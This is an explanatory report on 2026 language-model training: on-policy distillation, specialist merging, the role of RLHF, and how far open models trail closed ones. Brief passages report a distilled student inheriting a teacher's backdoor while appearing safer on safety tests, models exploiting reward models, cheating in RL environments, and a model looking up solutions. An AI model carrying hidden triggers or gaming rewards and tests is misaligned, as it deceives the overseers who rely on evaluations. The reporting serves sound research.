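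Traces seem to teach a model how to work through problems more than they teach it facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge. It scored 33.8% there, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Imitation's weakness at teaching facts has changed little since 2023.

The target was also narrower. Copying had already worked fairly well on single tasks in 2023, and DeepSeek focused R1's students on problems with definite answers. Outside those problems, the old gap between student and teacher remained. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge rates answers to difficult user requests, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 60.8 and R1 scored 92.3. On a creative writing test, the scores were 55.0 and 85.5.

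Checkable tasks helped indirectly, by making it possible to train R1 with RLVR and by making progress easier to measure, since a confident tone doesn't raise a model's score on AIME. Checking the teacher's individual answers seems to have mattered less, because filtering brought no clear benefit in OpenThoughts.

### How on-policy distillation works

RLVR tells the student only whether its whole answer was right, whereas on-policy distillation grades every token. Thinking Machines describes four steps:

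1. The student writes an answer, and software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens after the same preceding text.
3. Software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is the token's score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

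With $c_t$ for the prompt and the text so far, $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid c_t) - \log \pi_T(a\mid c_t)\big].$$

For example, suppose the question is 4 + 3 × 5, which equals 19. The student writes, "First, add 4 and 3 to get 7, then multiply by 5 to get 35." The probabilities of four of its tokens might be as follows.

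| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| "add" | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| "7" | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| "35" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The teacher's grades single out the word "add", where the solution went wrong. The final answer gets a slightly positive score even though it is wrong, because it follows from what came before. RLVR would have given every token the same negative score.

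If the student gives "add" and "multiply" a probability of 0.50 each, and the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98, the loss at that position is $0.5\log(0.50/0.02) + 0.5\log(0.50/0.98)$, or 1.27. Once training has reduced the student's probability of "add" to 0.1, the loss is only 0.08.

Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real answer. When asked how many ice cubes would remain in a hot frying pan, the student model treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher model gave the worst scores to tokens at the start of phrases that led the student astray, and it did not penalize the wrong final answer.

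The method needs very little new software. Thinking Machines notes that replacing the frozen starting model with the teacher in RLHF's existing KL penalty can take a single line of code. The teacher can also grade an answer before the student finishes it, which allows training on short pieces of text.

### Accuracy and cost

Qwen used this method for the six smaller models in its Qwen3 family. It first trained them to copy answers from larger Qwen3 models, then used on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages for small models that also process images.

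The Qwen team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to copy a teacher model's answers, and both trained only on mathematics and programming.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
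| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. But Song and Zheng point out that the figure of 1,800 hours excludes the computation used to make the teacher, and Qwen had trained its largest models with reinforcement learning. Developers save computation if they already have a teacher or can use one teacher for several students.

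The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the student solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 at least once after distillation, compared with 90.0% before distillation and 90.0% after reinforcement learning. That is a difference of one problem on a 30-question test, and the result for AIME 2025 was also one problem better. This agrees with the finding by Yue and colleagues that copying can add abilities where reinforcement learning does not, but it is weak evidence.

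Thinking Machines got a similar result in October 2025. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts dataset, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching the same level with more SFT would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation. The lower figure applies if the examples already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. Both are extrapolated from a trend line, since Thinking Machines did not train on 2 million examples.

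Thinking Machines had planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but a weaker one, Qwen3-8B, again worked better, though only slightly. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the model the company was training.

### Where on-policy distillation fails

A good teacher model can give poor feedback on a student's work because it has to judge text it would not have written, including mistakes. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a teacher becomes less likely to complete a mathematical solution correctly as the student's part gets longer. This is a particular concern for long tasks, and Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, question whether on-policy distillation can scale to them. They rescued failing runs by training the student on the teacher's answers first or by choosing prompts that suited the teacher.

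The two models also have to be compatible. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists causes of failure that include differences in how the models reason and how they divide text into tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

Another weakness is that a bad score doesn't indicate what the student should have written, which matters most when the student almost never produces the right next step. Developers can reduce this problem by using the teacher's probabilities for other tokens as well as the one the student chose. The loss can also improve while the answers get worse, for instance when the student starts producing repetitive or overlong text that the teacher gives high probability.

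The method seems better at teaching procedures than facts. Song and Zheng describe experiments on artificial tasks in which student models trained with the reverse KL could apply a procedure to new problems but had trouble learning facts their starting model lacked. The forward KL, which SFT uses, was better for facts, so a developer who wants to add knowledge still has a reason to use SFT.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the teacher. In one study that Song and Zheng cite, researchers ignored the teacher's grades and penalized the 20% of tokens that the student had given the lowest probability. The student improved about as much as it did with the teacher. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the student has gained the teacher's knowledge. But the study tested only one version of the method on fairly small students, so it doesn't show that teachers are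 unnecessary.

Students can also pick up hidden faults. When researchers gave a teacher a backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt led to harmful behavior, the student learned the backdoor from prompts containing the trigger. It also became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, so it would have appeared safer on a standard safety test.

### Access to the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written. Anyone can calculate these for an open model, and a company can calculate them for its own closed models. Outsiders normally can't get them in full for a closed model, so they have to work from its answers and any reasoning it shows. R1 was easy for outsiders to copy because DeepSeek had released the weights and its reasoning traces were visible.

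Song and Zheng describe several ways around this limit. One is to have a closed teacher continue an answer that the student has begun, which produces examples closer to the student's own work. Another is to train a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and to reward the student when its answers look like the teacher's. A third is to write a rubric based on the differences between the two models' answers. The last two methods grade whole answers, so they lose the main advantage of on-policy distillation, which is knowing where an answer went wrong.

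### Copying and reinforcement learning now overlap

As training methods, copying and reinforcement learning are no longer clearly separate. On-policy distillation uses the sampling and the algorithms of reinforcement learning to make a student behave like its teacher. It is easier to describe a method by who writes the text and what grades it:

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from |
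|---|---|---|
| SFT on traces | Teacher | Every token of the teacher's text |
| RLVR | Student | One check of the result |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's grade for every token |

Reinforcement learning also builds on copied text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its base model saw a significant amount of reasoning during pre-training, which helped it produce solutions that reinforcement learning could then select. DeepSeek partly addressed this by experimenting with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Qwen released before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, so its training data could not have included that model's output. Reinforcement learning still improved it.

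Copying and reinforcement learning still differ in where new ability comes from. A teacher model can grade only by its own standards, whereas a program that checks results can reward a solution that no existing model would have preferred. Students can sometimes beat their teachers. Song and Zheng cite a study in which students did so when they were the same size as the teacher or learned from several teachers, but a student smaller than its teacher still performed worse. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer of a small model can therefore skip most of the reinforcement learning if a good teacher is available, while a developer trying to build the strongest model has no better teacher to copy.

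## How central is human feedback to the way leading models are trained in 2026?

Developers still use human feedback to train leading chat models, but it is no longer the largest part of training. The training recipes published for open models in 2026 rely more on imitating other models' answers and on reinforcement learning with checkable results. Preference training mainly shapes how a model talks to its users. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose too little to show whether they use the same mix of methods.

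Calling RLHF "central" can mean that leading chat models use it, that it makes them pleasant and safe to use, or that it is the main source of their ability. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others.

### From one sequence to many specialists

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in one sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Other developers later repeated parts of that sequence, added to it and finally split it up. The dates and steps below come mostly from Lambert and Timbers's survey.

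| Date | Model | Main steps of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning with PPO |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | SFT, then repeated rounds of RLHF |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Six rounds of selection by a reward model, SFT and DPO |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), alternating with SFT |
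| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Six specialists, a merger by SFT, then mixed reinforcement learning |
| January 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT, about six specialists, a merger by on-policy distillation |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, tool use and general tasks in turn |
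| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Ten or more specialists, a merger by on-policy distillation |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, RLVR, more than ten specialists, two mergers by on-policy distillation |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialists, a merger by SFT, then more reinforcement learning |

Meta dropped InstructGPT-style reinforcement learning for Llama 3. In each round, it used rejection sampling to choose answers for SFT, as it had for Llama 2, then applied DPO and started the next round from the best resulting models. Most of the process still relied on preferences. According to Lambert and Timbers, closed developers at that time used many stages of RLHF.

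DeepSeek made RLVR the largest stage in training R1, and used SFT to copy and refine what reinforcement learning had produced. It used preferences only in the last round. NVIDIA followed a similar order for its open model Nemotron 3 Super. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls RLVR "the primary training stage". Reinforcement learning on software engineering came next, and RLHF came last, to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction.

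### Merging specialists into one model

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), a developer trains separate copies of a model for domains such as mathematics, coding and chat, then uses the copies as teachers for a single student. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The student answers a prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain grades every token. With $N$ teachers, training maximizes

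$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_{T_i}(y_t\mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\Big],$$

where $D_i$ is the set of prompts for domain $i$, $\pi_{T_i}$ is that domain's teacher, and $c_t$ is the prompt and the text so far. The number $\lambda_i$ sets how much the domain counts. If one of the teachers learned from human preferences, its $\lambda_i$ determines how strongly those preferences affect the final model.

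Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that these teachers are usually no larger than the student, because they start as the same model and get extra reinforcement learning in one domain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each expert with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using reward models suited to its field, before the experts are merged.

Developers turned to merging specialist models because training a single model on every domain with reinforcement learning had become difficult. Skills learned in one stage tend to fade during the next, and a batch that mixes many domains contains few examples of each. Training specialists separately also lets teams work in parallel.

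*MOPD* (2026) tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model against four alternatives: reinforcement learning on all domains together, reinforcement learning on one domain after another, SFT on fixed data, and combining the specialists' parameters directly. MOPD beat the best of them by 5.5 points on a normalized scale and closed 91% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher in every domain.

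The advantage of on-policy distillation over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be smaller than it appears. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reanalyzes data from a related project and reports that SFT matched on-policy distillation when it used better-tuned training settings and examples filtered by rejection sampling.

Some developers merge specialist models differently or not at all. Microsoft combined MAI-Thinking-1's three specialists by training on their reasoning traces, and Moonshot AI's account of Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention MOPD. GLM-5 is a borderline case. After its separate stages of reinforcement learning, a final round of distillation used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore skills that had weakened. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists both GLM-5 and Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, as adopters of MOPD.

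Merging specialists often confines human feedback to one or two of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialists, one for human preference and others for areas such as mathematics, search, safety and declining to answer.

### How NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA published an unusually complete account of one such recipe in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Even its pre-training data includes text written by other models, such as questions that a Qwen model generated from encyclopedia articles.

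The SFT examples come largely from other developers' open models. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million mathematics answers, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated 3.5 million reasoning traces for programming. For chat, NVIDIA took prompts from collections of real users' conversations, had GLM-5 generate several answers to each, and used a reward model to choose the best. NVIDIA deliberately included a weaker answer in an earlier turn of some conversations. The model being trained learns only from the last answer, so it practices recovering from a weak answer without learning to imitate it.

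The next stage is reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, including mathematics, programming, web search, office work, chat and safety. Each batch contains 512 prompts, with 16 answers to each. NVIDIA calls the whole stage reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), although chat requests rarely have an answer that a program can check.

NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialists, using different kinds of feedback. The software engineering specialist edits real code and earns a reward if its edits pass hidden tests. NVIDIA had to delete later versions of the code from the training environment so that the model couldn't look up the solution. The reasoning specialist learned mostly by copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with some reinforcement learning afterwards. Its score on Apex Shortlist, a hard reasoning test, rose from 68.9 to 85.4, just below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 85.5.

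NVIDIA trained the chat specialist with RLHF. It had found that larger models increasingly exploit the weaknesses of smaller reward models, so it built a judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra. The judge reasons in writing about two answers, scores each one and ranks them. It can apply written principles, so NVIDIA could correct a weakness in the chat specialist by changing the principles instead of retraining the judge. NVIDIA calls this RLHF, but in describing the chat specialist it doesn't say whether people or models made the comparisons that trained the judge.

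The last stage merges the specialist teachers into one student model. At first this worked poorly, because NVIDIA had trained many of the teachers and the student on different examples. A short warm-up round of SFT on the teachers' examples helped. On GDPval, a test of professional office tasks, merging raised the student's score from 28.9 to 46.7 with the warm-up, but only to 35.3 without it. The teacher scored 49.5. *MOPD* likewise reports that teachers must share the student's origin for training to be stable.

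| Source of learning | Where it enters Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training |
|---|---|
| Copied outputs | Most SFT examples; the reasoning, search and office specialists; the warm-up before merging |
| Checkable rewards | The broad reinforcement learning stage; specialists such as software engineering and competitive programming |
| AI feedback | The choice of chat examples for SFT; checks on copied reasoning; the chat specialist's rewards |
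| Human preferences | Probably the judge's training data |
| Grades from specialists | The final merger |

For its next model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA started the student and its teachers from the same checkpoint. In the second round of merging, it also limited how harshly a teacher could grade a token, by mixing the teacher's probability $\pi_T$ with the student's own probability $\pi_S$:

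$$\text{score} = \log\frac{0.2\,\pi_T + 0.8\,\pi_S}{\pi_S} \;\ge\; \log 0.8 \approx -0.22.$$

In the earlier arithmetic example, the student gave the mistaken token "add" a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gave it 0.02. The ordinary score was −3.22, and with this limit it would be −0.21. NVIDIA found that the limit made training more stable once the student had learned from one set of teachers.

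### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer. Its section on data and training doesn't mention human feedback or specify the rewards.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, gives more detail about the same model's training data. It lists public web text, material from partners, and conversations with ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to their privacy settings. It also lists text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models, including some from third parties, and examples of professional work by experienced people. It doesn't mention preference data, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI used none, because the form covers where data came from, not how the developer used it. Comparisons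 made by users or contractors could fall under several of its headings.

Anthropic comes closer to confirming that it uses human feedback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes post-training as making the model an assistant that fits the values in Claude's constitution, but that passage names no method. The next passage says that Anthropic hires workers through data platforms to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", without giving amounts or explaining how the workers' choices enter training. The card also reviews cheating in reinforcement learning environments, so preferences are evidently not the only source of rewards. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Claude Mythos 5, lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

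According to Hugging Face, Google's report on its open Gemma 3 models says that post-training relies on distillation from a large model that is already an assistant, and the recipe for Gemma 4 is similar. This reveals little about how Google trains its closed Gemini models, because a developer's strongest model has no better in-house model to copy.

RLHF is therefore still in use among open models and very likely in use at Anthropic. For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence is OpenAI's past practice, since OpenAI neither confirms nor denies using RLHF in its account of the model's training. It is harder to establish how much of the feedback still comes from people. In NVIDIA's RLHF, for example, a judge model scores the answers, and people can influence those scores only through the judge's training data and instructions.

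### Does RLHF make chat models pleasant and safe?

There is good evidence that RLHF makes chat models more pleasant to talk to. In DeepSeek-R1's last round of training, preference rewards improved chat far more than mathematics, though the helpfulness judgments came from a model rather than from people.

NVIDIA also relied on RLHF for this purpose in Nemotron 3.5 Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly with RLHF on newly collected preference data. A judge compared each of its answers with one from Google's Gemma 4 and averaged the scores for several criteria. During the merger, this teacher graded 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. The second round was much larger, so its overall share was about 27%, more than any other teacher's. NVIDIA gave it more prompts in the second round because chat quality had improved more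 slowly than reasoning and tool use. The share of prompts doesn't measure how much the model improved, but it shows that preference training is more than a minor final step.

Safety also depends on many other methods. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on about 135,000 safety examples with answers that a model wrote to fit a set policy. NVIDIA also trained it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, using a program that checks whether the model carries them out. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist an automated attacker, and credits reasoning with helping its models follow written policies. RLHF may contribute to these models' safety, but neither company presents it as the main cause in these accounts.

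Avoiding invented facts also seems to depend more on other rewards than on human feedback. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the model scored 4.8 on one test of this after SFT, 46.3 after RLVR and 78.7 after merging. NVIDIA had rewarded one of the model's teachers for declining to answer when it was unsure, and adjusted those rewards during training to balance accuracy against invention. The result fits Schulman's argument about guessing. NVIDIA also used some RLHF on this teacher, mainly to keep its answers helpful while it learned to decline.

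### Is RLHF the main source of their ability?

The published recipes give little support to this claim. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores after each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After merging | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
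| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The model was already strong at mathematics after SFT, before any reinforcement learning, so that ability came from pre-training and other models' answers. It improved most on tasks involving many steps of tool use, where the specialists had learned from checkable results or by imitating examples. Training for the instruction-following specialist included both RLHF and automatic checks.

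Merging closed only 17% of the gap to the teacher on HLE. According to NVIDIA, this was because the teacher had gained its lead by copying solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had never seen and would rarely write itself. On-policy distillation grades the student's own outputs, so it has few such solutions to grade.

NVIDIA merged all the specialists together, so the chat specialist may have contributed to these scores. Merging the other specialists with and without it would test this directly. None of the tests in the table measures how much people like the answers, which is what RLHF is most likely to improve.

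The choice of model to copy can also affect the trained model's ability. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA replaced DeepSeek V4 Pro with Kimi K3 as the main source of reasoning examples. Performance had largely stopped improving after one pass through DeepSeek's examples but kept improving over several passes through Kimi's, perhaps because Kimi's reasoning was more concise and took longer to learn.

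Outsiders can't break down the training of the strongest closed models in the same way. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but a model's gains from reinforcement learning could come from human preferences (RLHF), checkable tasks (RLVR) or both. OpenAI's account of training its models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes sounds closer to RLVR than to RLHF.

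## How far do open models trail closed ones, and why?

In the second half of 2026, the best open models were about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. The gap is usually larger on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. Differences in computing power explain the overall gap better than differences in human feedback. In 2023, Meta gave an open model extensive RLHF, but it was still far behind GPT-4. A year later, Meta matched the best closed models by using about 47 times as much computation as it had for the 2023 model. The gap also depends on which companies choose to release their weights.

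### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates take the best open model's score and look for the date when a closed model first reached it. If $F(t)$ is the best closed score on date $t$ and $O(t)$ is the best open score, then

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : F(s) \ge O(t)\}, \qquad \text{gap in points}(t) = F(t) - O(t).$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on December 3, 2026, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first closed model to do as well, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

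Other groups use different tests. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag since 2023 using its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and it published a new estimate in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading Chinese models, and CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Two estimates cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch.

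| Published | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | Epoch's general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including unpublished tests | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
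| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis's general index | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis's general index | 6 months |

CAISI's method comes from school testing, with models in place of students. It estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task. The model solves the task with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns a difference in reward into a win rate. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like Elo, on which DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

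In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, but only on cybersecurity. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give the lag in months. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It never managed to run code of its choosing in 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser's software. The best models did so in about 20 of them. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is quite uncertain because it rests only on those 41 tasks.

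### Why months and points can disagree

Open models' lag in months and their gap in points can change independently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, with the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, but the gap in points changes only when someone releases a better model. When a closed developer makes a large advance, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag still grows by only a day.

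The same lag in months means a larger gap in points when progress is faster. On Epoch's index, the best closed models improved by about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, so the pace had risen to more than two points a month. An open model four months behind would trail by about 4 points at the earlier pace and about 9 at the later one. These figures are rough because old scores shift slightly when Epoch updates the index.

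The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that much progress, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, yet Epoch put the lag at only four months.

Part of the reason is that Epoch used a lenient standard for catching up. It recalculated its scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the previous November.

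### Is the gap growing?

The increase in Epoch's estimate of the lag from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend. The earlier estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch calculated the two averages in different ways.

Other studies disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* (2026) finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models are catching up faster. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of an era of AI agents.

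These findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each era, and closed developers had usually released something better by then. The measured lag also depends on which model is chosen as the first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

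Whether an open model has caught up can depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues judged that DeepSeek had matched o1-preview by May 2025. But on the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, no open model had matched o1's advance 11 months after its release. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Together, these studies don't show a clear trend.

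### Why private tests show larger gaps

*How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests most directly. It uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and sets a series of target scores on each, usually five percentage points apart. The lag for each target is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model reaching it. For example, o1-preview reached several targets on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this method, open models in spring 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

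CAISI found a similar difference for one model, DeepSeek V4. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2.

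| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private part (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

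One likely reason public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models is that open developers tune their models to those benchmarks. They may fail to remove test questions from their training data, or build training tasks that closely resemble the test. Closed developers can do the same, but Epoch suspects open developers do it more. This tuning doesn't explain why the gap exists.

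Some of the difference between the private and public test results may come from the difficulty and type of the tasks rather than their secrecy. Every model scores above 90% on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a gap to show. DeepSeek V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI doesn't count among its held-out tests.

Private tests can make open models look worse than they are. To keep the questions from a model's developer, researchers often test a copy hosted by another company, and faults in the hosting software can lower the model's scores. This probably didn't affect CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. Closed models may also have an advantage on some private tests. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which could have raised its models' scores.

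For real work, people sometimes prefer a model with lower benchmark scores. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but their firm preferred Fable for daily use, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

### Computing power and base models

If computing power explains the gap, open models should come close to closed ones when they are trained with as much of it, and trail when they are trained with much less. Epoch's data mostly fit this prediction. The table gives Epoch's estimates of training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

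| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Llama 2 70B (open) | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
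| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Llama 3.1's score comes from the October 2025 edition of the index and the others from the May 2026 edition, so small differences mean little.

Meta trained Llama 2 with about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's compute, and Llama 2 scored 13 points lower than GPT-4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with nearly twice GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. This fits the argument Gudibande and colleagues made in 2023 that weak base models held open models back.

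OpenAI released the open GPT-OSS-120B two days before the closed GPT-5, and presumably could have used the same methods and human data for both. GPT-OSS-120B scored 9 points lower, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Epoch's speculative estimate suggests that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for GPT-5. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to give away its best model, so compute may not account for the whole difference.

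Compute alone doesn't determine a model's rank. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch's speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is about eight times its estimate for GPT-5, yet xAI's Grok 4 scored lower. Amazon is one of the world's largest computing providers, but Ergo was still about six months behind. Amazon's total capacity doesn't show how much Ergo used, however.

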